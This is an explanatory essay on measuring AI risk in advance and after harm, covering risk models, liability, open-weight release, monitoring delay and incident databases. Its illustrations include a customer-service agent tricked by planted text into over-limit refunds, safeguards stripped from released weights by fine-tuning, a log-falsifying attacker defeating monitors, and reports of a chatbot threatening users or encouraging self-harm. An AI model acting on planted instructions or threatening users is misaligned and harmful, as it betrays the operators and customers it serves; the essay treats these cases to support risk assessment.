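# Measuring AI risk before and after harm: advance estimates, incident counts, and how monitoring updates the estimates

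## What it means to measure risk before and after harm

The risk of an AI system is the chance that it causes or contributes to harm, combined with how bad the harm would be. An *ex ante* metric, from the Latin for "before the event", estimates in advance how likely a harm is and how large it would be. An *ex post* metric is a count or rate of harm that has already happened, such as deaths, money lost, or incidents per million uses. Older industries use both. Nuclear engineers estimate the yearly frequency of core damage at reactors that have never had any, and road-safety agencies count deaths per mile driven.

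"Ex ante" and "ex post" have other meanings in ethics and law. Moral philosophers argue over whether to judge a risky policy ex ante, by the prospects it gives each person, or ex post, by who ends up better or worse off. Measurement cannot settle that dispute, because it is about fairness. Lawyers call regulation ex ante because it sets duties before anyone is hurt, and liability ex post because a court orders payment afterwards. These legal terms describe when the law steps in, not which kind of measurement is used. A regulator may act on incident counts, and a court weighing negligence may ask what a competent advance estimate would have shown.

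### Hazard, incident, near miss, exposure

In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, Perset and Aranda (2024) drew up definitions for the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The definitions are based on the difference between actual and potential harm. They define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Harm covers injury to physical or mental health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident.

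Safety engineers use "hazard" for something more static, a potential source of harm, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies that usage to the most capable AI models. This sense is more useful for measurement because it separates the source of harm from the chance that harm occurs. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, illustrate the difference with an ocean, a hazard that poses a great risk to someone crossing it in a rowboat but a small risk to someone crossing it in a liner. Similarly, a model's ability to write working attack code is a hazard, and the risk depends on who can use the model and what obstacles they face. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk over time, makes the general point that a model's risk changes with the data, the computing resources and the conditions of use.

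A near miss, or precursor, is an event that could have led to serious harm but did not. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, which makes counting a little awkward because a near miss has a date and leaves a record, while a dangerous ability can go unused for years.

Exposure is how much people use a system, measured in miles, queries, users or hours. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "the opportunity for harm to occur". Dividing the number of incidents by exposure gives an incident rate. For self-driving cars, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) measures exposure using California's records of miles driven autonomously. Most AI products have no comparable public figure.

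### Risk as a list of scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick, two engineers who wrote with nuclear power in mind, held that a risk analysis answers what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be if it happened. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario, a probability and a measure of damage, and the risk is the full set of these triplets. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that standards bodies define risk differently, and that one widely used standard defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good surprises as well as bad. For safety work, Ziosi and colleagues prefer the narrower definition of risk as the probability and severity of harm, which is close to Kaplan and Garrick's.

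A scenario is usually a chain. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, give one from the gas industry, in which the shutdown system fails to stop a leak, the gas ignites, the firefighting system puts the fire out in about an hour, and the plant loses twenty days of production with nobody hurt. Some barriers fail and some hold, and the loss depends on which. A risk model is an explicit chain of this sort, from hazard to harm, with a number attached to each step. In its simplest form the arithmetic is:

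expected harm per year = frequency of the starting event × probability that the chain completes × size of the loss

The frequency is in events per year. The probability is conditional. It is the chance that, once the starting event has happened, everything else the harm requires also happens. If the chain has several links, this is the product of each link's probability given that the earlier links have occurred. The loss is an average over the chains that end in harm. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, writes the formula per use of the system, as the chance of a failure, times the chance that the failure causes harm after the safeguards have acted, times the average severity. Multiplying by the number of uses in a year gives the yearly figure.

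To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose a shop runs a customer-service agent, an AI system that talks to customers and can issue refunds. The agent handles a million conversations a year. In one of every 10,000, text planted by somebody tricks the agent into requesting a refund above its limit, which makes 100 starting events a year. A separate check on the payment server misses one in 20 of these requests, so five wrongful refunds go out each year, at an average of $400 each. The expected harm from this scenario is $2,000 a year.

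In a rarer scenario, a faulty software update switches off the payment check once in ten years, and in one out of twenty such failures a fraud ring notices before the staff do and takes $2 million. The same formula gives 0.1 × 0.05 × $2,000,000, or $10,000 a year. Expected harm over both scenarios is the sum, $12,000 a year. The expected harms can be added even if the scenarios depend on one another, provided that no loss is counted twice.

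Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to define risk as "probability times consequence", because that treats a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as the same whenever the products match. A shop with $1 million in the bank can absorb a $10,000 loss every year indefinitely, but not a single loss of $2 million. Expected harm is useful for adding and comparing risks, but it must be reported with the list of scenarios. This matters even more when the damage is irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo it or compensate for it.

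The figure also needs a stated event and period. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) uses the example "AI interaction causes harm", which is improbable for any single interaction but much more likely to happen at least once in a year. In the invented shop, the chance that a given conversation ends in a wrongful refund is one in 200,000. The chance of at least one such refund in the year is above 99 percent, if the cases are independent. Both figures are correct, so a company could make its system sound safe by quoting only the first.

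Before launch, nobody knows that the shop will see 100 planted instructions a year. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish a frequency, what one would find by repeating something many times and counting, from a probability, a degree of belief given the evidence. An analyst who does not know a frequency can still state a prior, which is a range of plausible values weighted by how likely each seems, based on general knowledge and the record of similar systems. When the agent's own logs arrive, the analyst uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, to turn the prior into a posterior, which shifts weight toward the values that make those logs likely. The posterior can differ from the prior even if the agent has not changed, because the analyst has more evidence.

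### The stages of a model's life

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of a general-purpose AI model into six stages: data collection, two phases of training, integration into a product, deployment, and monitoring afterwards. It counts use inside the developer's own company as deployment. For measurement, it is convenient to regroup the stages as before training, during training, internal use, release, and after release.

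Before training there is no model to test, so any risk estimate is a forecast based on plans and earlier models. During training, developers can test saved versions of the model. A test score used to estimate one step of a risk model is called a key risk indicator. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers safeguards, such as tighter security, when a model reaches it. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that test scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output, because they measure performance on a test, while decisions must be based on the likelihood and amount of harm. At release, the developer can compare an estimate of likelihood and harm with a risk threshold, the highest probability and severity of harm that someone has decided to accept.

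For the refund agent, the measurements would look roughly like this.

| Stage | Estimated in advance | Counted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | How easily planted text will fool the planned model, judged from earlier models | Wrongful refunds by human clerks and older software |
| During training | Share of staged attacks that produce an over-limit request, at successive saved versions | Harms from development itself, such as misuse of customer records as training data |
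| Internal use | Share of over-limit requests that get past the payment check; yearly loss at the planned scale | Blocked and completed over-limit requests per thousand staff sessions |
| Release | Expected loss per year with a range, and the chance of a ruinous loss, set against the risk threshold | Incidents and near misses from a limited pilot |
| After release | Revised estimate for the coming year and for the next version | Wrongful refunds per million conversations, money lost, accounts disclosed |

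A metric is ex ante or ex post depending on whether it is taken before or after a particular harm, not just before or after release, so both kinds are used at every stage. Perset and Aranda note that development can do harm before any broad deployment, for instance by infringing copyright. A company whose agent has been live for two years still needs an advance estimate of the harms the agent has not yet caused.

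Srivastava uses a refund agent of this kind, also with invented figures, to show which test informs which factor. In 3 of 20 staged attacks, a planted note gets the agent to request a refund above its limit. The company adds an independent check on the payment server, and reviewers from outside the team that built the agent then force 60 over-limit requests, none of which completes. At 95 percent confidence, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 6 percent per forced attempt, not per conversation. It helps estimate the probability that the chain completes. The staged attacks don't measure how often anyone plants a note, which has to be estimated from logs or the experience of other shops.

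After launch, Srivastava's shop compares attempted with completed refunds every day. An over-limit request that the server blocks is a near miss, and one that goes through is an incident. The shop couldn't tell the two apart if it recorded only its losses, or if it graded the agent on its replies, since the agent can give the customer a sensible answer while sending the wrong instruction to the payment system.

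An agent can cause harm without malfunctioning. If the refund policy is unfair to some customers, an agent that follows it faithfully will hurt them, and the starting event is an ordinary conversation. Harm can also be non-financial. Srivastava rates the disclosure of one customer's account to another as only moderately severe, but applies the strictest rules to it because it is irreversible.

Some of the loss would occur without the agent, because human clerks also pay out wrongful refunds. The clerks' losses are the baseline risk, which is the level of risk when AI gives little or no help. Uplift is the increase over that baseline that comes from access to the AI system. If clerks in the invented shop had lost $9,000 a year, the agent's expected $12,000 would be an uplift of $3,000. Srivastava observes that uplift can also be negative.

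### Why each kind of number needs the other

An advance estimate gives how much harm to expect and how bad it could get, while an incident rate measures how much harm has occurred for a given amount of use. In the invented shop, the two differ sharply because the $2 million fraud happens only about once in 200 years. In almost every year, the accounts show only about $2,000 in wrongful refunds. An auditor who relied on the accounts alone would underestimate the agent's expected cost by a factor of six, even though the accounts were accurate.

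The auditor needs a model of how the unseen loss would come about in order to estimate it from the records. With that model, the auditor can use each update that switched off the payment check, and each hour before someone noticed, to estimate the risk of a fraud that has never occurred. Past incidents elsewhere can help even earlier. *RiskLens* (2026) describes a tool that ranks historical incident reports by their relevance to a product that designers are still planning. When a harm is too large or too permanent to learn from by suffering it, an advance estimate is the only number available in time.

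The estimate may be badly wrong, and its author cannot find out without data. The figure of one missed request in twenty was an assumption. If the logs eventually show 300 over-limit requests, of which 45 were paid out, the assumed rate was too low by a factor of three, and so was the expected loss from ordinary wrongful refunds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes post-deployment assessment as a comparison of real outcomes with the earlier risk analysis, which requires a written record of that analysis.

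Incident counts need careful interpretation before anyone uses them to correct an advance estimate of risk. Mengesha and colleagues warn that a raw count depends on how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the system, and how often it does harm per use. If an agent's wrongful refunds double while its conversations also double, the increase isn't evidence that the agent has become more dangerous. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect monitoring data after release, but it does not prescribe a method for analyzing the data. As of spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no agreed way to compare AI incident data over time.

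## Deciding which harms need an estimate in advance

An advance estimate takes work to build, and many harms don't need one. If a shop's chatbot quotes the wrong opening hours, the owner can count the complaints, apologize and correct the text. Counting fails for rare, huge harms, like the $2 million fraud that almost never appears in the refund shop's accounts.

A hypothetical AI billing tool causes 1,000 losses a year of $10,000 each, or $10 million in total. A second hypothetical system has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a single $100 billion loss, so its expected harm is $100 million a year, ten times as much. After recording losses for one year, the billing tool's owner knows the yearly loss to within several percent. The second system's owner could record losses for ten years and have a 99 percent chance (0.999^10) of seeing none. The records would most likely also be empty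 if the true annual chance were one in a million.

Size and rarity are not the only things that matter. Six questions help to sort the harms.

| Question | An advance estimate matters less if | An advance estimate matters more if |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo the harm? | A refund or repair restores what the victim lost | People die, secrets leak, or copies spread beyond recall |
| Could the responsible party pay for it? | The loss is small beside the party's assets | The loss exceeds those assets, or money cannot make it good |
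| Would the first event teach a lesson that someone can still use? | Similar events will follow, and people remain to prevent them | The first event does most of the damage, or the next one will look different |
| Is there time to respond? | The harm builds up slowly while logs reveal it | The harm is complete before anyone notices |
| Can many copies fail together? | Each copy fails on its own | One flaw or one attack reaches every copy |
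| What does acting early cost? | The precaution is cheap enough to take without a calculation | The precaution is expensive, so the decision depends on how likely the harm is |

A single answer in the right-hand column can be enough for a harm to need an advance estimate. In Srivastava's example, disclosing a customer's account to a stranger is cheap to compensate and may show up in the next day's logs, but nobody can undo the disclosure.

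### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, explained why an irreversible decision deserves more caution than its average payoff suggests. Someone who waits can still decide later, when they may know more. The value of keeping the choice open is called option value.

Take an invented project that pays 10 in each of two periods and has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. By the end of the first period, everyone will know whether it is. Suppose first that the danger is a loss of 200, and that starting a dangerous project at all makes the loss unavoidable. Then:

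start now: 10 + 10 − 0.1 × 200 = 0

wait one period: 0.9 × 10 = 9

Waiting forgoes the first payment, but the owner then starts the project only if it is safe. Now suppose instead that the owner can stop a dangerous project after the first period, at a cost of 20, before it does any damage:

start now, stop if dangerous: 10 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 17

Waiting is still worth 9, so the owner should start. The chance of danger is the same in both versions, but the decision changes because the owner can back out in only one of them.

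Starting at once can be better than waiting even when a loss is irreversible. If the chance of danger is p, starting now is worth 20 − 200p and waiting is worth 10 − 10p, so starting now is better whenever p is below about 5.3 percent. Someone has to judge whether p is below that threshold, and they can't do it by counting this project's failures, because the first failure would be the loss of 200.

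The result also depends on the owner learning something by waiting. If a period passes and nobody learns anything, the owner faces the same 10 percent danger for only a single payment. The project is then worth 10 − 20 = −10, so the owner turns it down and waiting is worth nothing. Now suppose a safety study never raises a false alarm but catches only half of dangerous projects. Starting after a clean result would be worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.05 × (10 − 200), or −0.5, so the owner should still refuse. The study has to catch about 53 percent of dangerous projects before it is worth waiting for. Some dangers appear only in use, and for those a small trial that the owner can stop is better than any delay. By this reasoning, a pause in deploying an AI system is worth little unless someone uses the time to test it.

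### Why nobody can take back released weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can withdraw the model, tighten its filters or close an abuser's account. This resembles the invented project that the owner can stop. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download, copy and run them on private machines, and the developer cannot delete those copies.

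*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes the risks of released models as spreading internationally and irreversibly. It adds that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. One way is fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on new examples. Releasing a safer version later does not help, since people who want the old one already have it.

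Releasing a model for download also makes it much harder to count harm afterwards. The operator of a hosted model has logs that show how much people use it and many of the attempts to misuse it. For a downloaded model, nobody has a full record of incidents or of use, and both are needed to calculate an incident rate.

An irreversible release does not necessarily cause irreversible harm. Most people who download a model do nothing dangerous with it, and Casper and Mindermann say open-weight models have unique benefits for research and customization. Before publishing a model, the developer needs a risk estimate for the most dangerous version that someone else could make from it. Casper and Mindermann therefore prioritize tests in which the developer deliberately retrains the model to be harmful. They consider careful filtering of the training data to be the safeguard that is currently hardest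 to remove.

Open-weight models are an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. If that gap holds, people will be able to download a model with a comparable dangerous ability 3 to 12 months after it first appears in a closed model. Developers and governments can use that time only if someone measures the ability when it first appears.

### Harms that the responsible party cannot pay for

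Liability law can control risk without an official estimate. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) sets out the standard model. A firm spends x on care, the probability of an accident p(x) falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. The best level of care for society minimizes x + p(x)h. If the firm must pay h whenever it causes an accident, this sum is also its own expected cost, so it chooses that level out of self-interest. The court only has to observe the harm, while the firm, which knows its product best, estimates the risk privately.

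The argument fails if the firm's assets A are smaller than h, because the firm then minimizes x + p(x)A. If the firm responsible for the earlier 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion loss has $10 billion in assets, its own expected loss is $10 million a year, while the total expected loss is $100 million. A safeguard that costs $30 million a year and halves the chance of disaster would reduce the total expected loss by $50 million a year but the firm's by only $5 million, so a firm that considers only its own balance sheet will refuse it.

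Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it owes. Larger awards don't solve this problem, because a bankrupt firm pays no more for a larger judgment. Shavell notes that when injurers escape liability part of the time, courts can restore the incentive to take care by raising damages in proportion.

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) names four factors that should decide between liability and regulation: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the parties could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them for it, and what each system costs to run. Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical civil wrong, while activities with serious hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints. Regulation can work on firms without large assets because it is based on expected harm rather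 than actual harm, but this also makes it difficult, because someone has to estimate the expected harm.

How far this applies to AI depends on the company and the loss. No company can compensate people who are killed. The largest developers could survive a claim that would bankrupt a start-up. But their market value is an unreliable guide to what they could pay, because it reflects expected future business that a disaster might destroy.

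Compulsory insurance is one possible remedy. An insurer that will have to pay for harm has reason to inspect its clients and charge more for careless work, but an insured client has less reason to be careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) weighs these two effects. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, concludes that insurance could reduce catastrophic risk from the leading developers, but that the right kind of market is unlikely to form by itself. Trout prefers a legal mandate that leads to one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual (owned by its policyholders). Such an insurer would still need advance estimates, because it has to set premiums before any catastrophe has occurred.

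AI also makes lawsuits harder to bring. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (Abiri, 2025) collects three arguments from legal scholars for regulating AI in advance. AI systems are complex and opaque, so victims struggle to prove what caused their injury. Many of the harms go unnoticed or are hard to measure. A regulator can influence a system's design before it hurts anyone, whereas a court mostly compensates people afterwards. Abiri accepts these arguments for quantifiable dangers but doubts that they cover every harm. For instance, a gradual loss of trust in sources of information may never yield a usable risk figure, before or after the fact.

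*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) takes the opposite side, arguing that even sophisticated lists of risks cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only in real use, and that legal scholars have neglected what should happen after harm occurs. It discusses reforms that would make a victim's case easier, such as presuming that an AI product was defective unless the developer proves otherwise. Such reforms would help with opacity and with injurers who escape suit, but not with developers that cannot pay.

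In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that regulators set imperfect standards because they know too little about each firm's risk, and that liability falls short because some injurers escape suit or cannot pay, so using both is generally better than using either alone. Liability also costs less to administer, according to Shavell (2012), because courts examine a firm's conduct under the negligence rule only when harm has occurred, while a regulator has to check compliance all the time. For frequent harms that injurers can pay for, that is a good reason to count incidents first and save advance estimates for other harms.

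### Lessons, response time and shared failures

After a plane crash, investigators can recommend a repair to every aircraft of the same type. This works because most of the fleet is still flying and the next failure would probably resemble the last. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes harms for which this approach could not work. It calls a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. Grey and Segerie argue that existential risks must be prevented because nobody could learn from the failure and do better. This follows from the definition and doesn't show how likely such an event is. They acknowledge that people disagree about how much attention these risks should get compared with harms already under way.

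Lessons can also become outdated after much smaller events. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) point out in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that a competent attacker works to invalidate the frequencies an analyst would calculate from past incidents. If a company blocks one way of tricking its agent, the next attack will probably use another.

Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve System, also give a way to check whether there is time to respond. They compare how long a fault takes to cause a breach with how long the operator takes to notice and react. In their model the average time to notice is

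delay = interval between checks × (½ + ln(1/α) / D)

where α is the tolerated rate of false alarms and D measures how much each check reveals about whether something is wrong. In their illustration, a trading agent drifts toward its borrowing limit and will reach it in 20 seconds. With a check every tenth of a second, α at 0.001 and D at 0.2, the monitor notices after about 3.5 seconds and needs another 0.05 to react, which is fast enough. With a check every 30 seconds, the same formula gives more than 17 minutes. An operator who tolerates fewer false alarms has to accept a longer delay.

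Shared failures are easy to overlook because they can leave the expected harm unchanged. Suppose 1,000 firms each run an agent with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $10 million error. The total expected harm is $10 million a year. If the agents fail independently, most years have between zero and three errors, and the firms can learn from each one. If the whole risk comes from a single flaw in a model that all the agents use, 999 years out of 1,000 have no errors, and in the remaining year all the agents fail, for a loss of $10 billion.

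Nagaraj and Lee prove more generally that as the number of agents grows, the independent part of the risk averages out and the shared part remains. The same holds for the systems that monitor the agents. If N monitors each have an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have correlation r, the variance of their average error is σ²(r + (1 − r)/N). When r is 0.3, averaging a thousand monitors still leaves about 30 percent of the variance of a single monitor. For example, if an attacker falsifies a log, five monitors that all read that log will all miss the attack.

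Running different models is the usual way to keep agents from failing together, but it doesn't always work. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents with nothing in common can still fail together if they copy one another more under stress, as traders do in a panic.

### When review and reversal cannot replace prevention

Operators usually plan to review an agent's actions and undo the bad ones. Nagaraj and Lee ask how well this can work when some actions are irreversible, such as a payment that nobody can recall or the export of a confidential database. Their model has three controls. Review blocks harmful actions, reversal limits or repairs the damage, and prevention makes the agent unable to take the dangerous action, for example by never giving it the credentials. They measure risk by expected shortfall, which is the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of cases.

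Without prevention, they prove, no amount of review and reversal can bring the expected shortfall below

θ × min(1, p / w)

where θ is the smallest loss that counts as catastrophic, p is the probability of a catastrophe per session under the worst attack scenario considered, and w is the fraction of sessions counted as the worst. In their illustration θ is $50,000, p is about 0.59 percent and w is 1 percent. Catastrophes therefore make up about 59 percent of the worst sessions, each costing at least $50,000, and the average over those sessions is at least $29,700. The operator in the example had set a limit of $2,500. The cheapest design that meets the limit prevents about 99 percent of the catastrophic actions, even though prevention has the highest unit cost of the three controls.

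A second version of the result adds time. If irreversible events arrive at random at a rate Λ, the chance of at least one by time T is 1 − e^(−ΛT). Installing more monitors or checking more often does not change this chance. In the model, only prevention reduces it, by lowering Λ.

Both results rest on strong assumptions. For the first, Nagaraj and Lee assume that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. If review stops a share q of such actions, the minimum shrinks by that share, and in the example it no longer rules out a design without prevention once q passes about 92 percent. For the second, they assume that the irreversible step takes no time and that monitoring doesn't affect its rate. These assumptions almost amount to the conclusion that only prevention can reduce such events, because they rule out any other way of affecting them. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this and call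 the first result "an architecture claim" that one has to defend for each system. Their figures are illustrative and do not come from a real deployment.

The theorem is still useful because a designer can check whether its assumptions hold. If a bank holds large transfers for an hour before they become final, reviewers have time to act, and the second assumption no longer holds. Nagaraj and Lee count such a delay as prevention because it changes what the agent can do. Someone who counts it as review will find the theorem less striking but would probably build the same system.

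They also warn that a limit can look strict without being so. A rule allowing at most one irreversible catastrophe per 1,000 sessions would permit 1,000 catastrophes a year in a system that handles a million sessions a year. For harm the operator can reverse, they find that fast monitoring is decisive.

### How much evidence to demand first

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI abilities advance quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may expose society to serious harm.

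In 2024, the dispute centered on SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects the objections. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. Newsom vetoed the bill and asked for an approach based on empirical evidence and science. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a milder position in an article on evidence-based AI policy, asking for a high standard of evidence only where a policy is "highly committal".

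A strict requirement for observed mass casualties would rule out acting in advance on the harms that fail most of the tests above. It is more reasonable to ask for evidence of the steps that might lead to such harm, and there is more of that evidence now than in 2024. Casper and Mindermann report that misuse has grown steeply, particularly in cyberattacks and sexual abuse imagery, and that some models outscore PhD-level experts on certain tests of biological and chemical misuse. These findings can inform an estimate of catastrophic harm, but they don't show that such harm has happened or is likely.

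Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased, so a policy of waiting for it will systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers favor what is easy to measure, so they study openly prejudiced statements more than subtler bias. A good record can also mislead, as nine successful launches did before the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986. Companies that regulation would affect produce much of the research, and the article on evidence-based policy did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had industry ties.

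Casper and colleagues also compare the call for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries. The comparison is a fair reason to be wary of motives, but it proves little about AI because they picked cases in which the danger turned out to be real. Such cases can't show how often early warnings are right.

Casper and colleagues make a stronger case for their practical proposal. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They list 15 regulatory goals meant to help governments identify and study AI risks, and argue that ignorance about a risk is a reason to adopt such rules sooner. Option value supports this argument, because waiting is useful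 only if it produces information, and mandatory disclosure is one way to produce it.

The two camps are closer on this point than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and co-authors also want model evaluations, incident reporting and monitoring but, according to Casper and colleagues, leave open what part regulators should play. The remaining dispute is largely over whether governments should compel companies to produce the evidence.

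### False alarms and the case for resilience

Precaution also harms people, though they are harder to identify. If a regulator delays a medical tool that would have been safe, some patients go without it. Suppose that only one in 100 projects like the invented one with the irreversible loss is dangerous. If all 100 were delayed by one period, 99 of the delays would be false alarms. Together, the delays would avoid one loss of 200 but forgo payments of 1,010, about five times as much.

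*Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that any safety measure should reduce harm, produce few false positives or false negatives, and cost less than the harm it averts. The post expresses doubt that anyone can show this for general-purpose models, whose uses nobody can list in advance. Where the probabilities are unknown, it recommends comparing the worst outcome of releasing a system with the worst outcome of withholding it, including the benefits people would miss. It recommends that regulators block a release only when "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent.

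In the work of Arrow, Fisher and Henry, waiting means delaying the irreversible step. In the AEI post it means almost the reverse, because the regulator waits while the system is already in use. Each policy is meant to avoid a different mistake, and the choice between them depends on which mistake is easier to correct. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released, but a legislature can repeal a bad rule, although rules acquire defenders and repeal may take years.

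Some researchers would rather put more effort into coping with harm than into predicting it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for resilience in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), which they wrote with Rishi Bommasani, calls societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier rejected estimates of the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI, arguing that no past data exist to calibrate them. Resilience appeals to people who hold that view because a hospital that can run without its computers is better off whether the probability of an attack is 1 percent or 20 percent.

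Some people who want advance estimates also support the idea. The 2026 Singapore agenda made resilience a fourth area of research, alongside risk assessment, safer development and control, because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was insufficient. Its priorities include patching software faster, sharing reports of serious incidents, and screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA. Casper and Mindermann report that new models have abruptly raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent, so fast repair has become urgent. They consider resilience essential once a model's weights are public, because nobody can then rely on prevention.

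Resilience can change a harm's result on the sorting tests. Backups make lost data recoverable, and faster patching gives defenders time. Resilience works best against harms that a society can survive and repair, and helps little against those it cannot recover from. It also has to be in place beforehand. A health ministry stockpiling ventilators or vaccine doses against an engineered pandemic has to choose a quantity before the first patient falls ill, which requires some estimate of how likely and how large the outbreak would be.

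## Counting harm after it happens

Most of the public record of harm from AI comes from news stories, which two free databases collect and sort. Companies must also report some incidents to governments, but those reports rarely become public.

### Two databases of news reports

The AI Incident Database (AIID) covers any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system, even if the allegation is unproven. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors check the submissions and group those about the same event under one incident. Mengesha and colleagues report that by mid-2026 the database held 1,460 incidents drawn from 5,866 submissions, mostly news articles. 123 named contributors had sent in 84 percent of the submissions, and most of them pass on stories they happen to read.

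The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is largely automatic. A news-monitoring service supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard or neither, using the OECD's definitions. In mid-2026 the monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

AIM's total is six times the AIID's, partly because AIM counts some events more than once. It processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so when a death leads to a lawsuit months later, it can count the lawsuit as a new incident. It also includes articles about general trends. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and trend stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

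Many more harms never enter either database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm has to pass. Somebody must notice it, recognize AI as the cause, make a record, and pass the record to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. The losses compound, so if 70 percent of one type of harm passes each filter, about 12 percent reaches the database, while if 40 percent of another type passes each filter, only 0.4 percent does.

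Incident counts most easily capture sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking consumers. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes people from certain postcodes. No single applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

The AIID relies on newspapers for its incidents, so more press coverage can also produce more entries, which can then produce more coverage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* recounts how an AIID blog post in early 2026 described deepfake fraud, which uses AI-generated likenesses of real people, as a "default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* ran a headline about deepfake fraud on an industrial scale and attributed it to a study.

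### Why a count is not a rate

The number of incidents in a database is a product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × share of harms that reach the database

Suppose that people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot in one year, that one conversation in 100,000 does harm, and that one harm in 100 is recorded in an incident database. The database then contains 10 of the 1,000 harms. The next year, people have 300 million conversations, the developer halves the rate of harm, and journalists take more interest, so three harms in 100 are recorded. The database now contains 45 of that year's 1,500 harms. The yearly count has grown by a factor of 4.5, while the number of harms has grown by half and the rate of harm per conversation has halved.

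An analyst who doesn't know what share of harms reaches the database can still compare two years if the share is the same in both, because the share cancels out. For this reason, Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than absolute numbers. The comparison fails if journalists start covering a subject, a company starts searching its logs, or a new law widens the duty to report.

### Setting harm against exposure

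Mengesha and colleagues first define what to count. Their SORT format (subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe) produces questions of the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" In their main example, the subject is conversations between US users and conversational AI systems. The opportunity is that the user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is that the system encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

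Next, analysts estimate harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best available evidence. They prefer direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as official crash filings. If there is none, they combine partial sources, and if they cannot do that, they ask experts for a plausible range. They give no estimate if the experts cannot agree or if the range spans more than a factor of 100. Incident databases give only a minimum estimate of harm.

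Nobody publishes a count of the conversations in the example, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number from partial sources. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues used several traffic estimates to calculate that weekly US users of all chatbots rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They then applied the 0.15 percent to each week's users to get the exposure.

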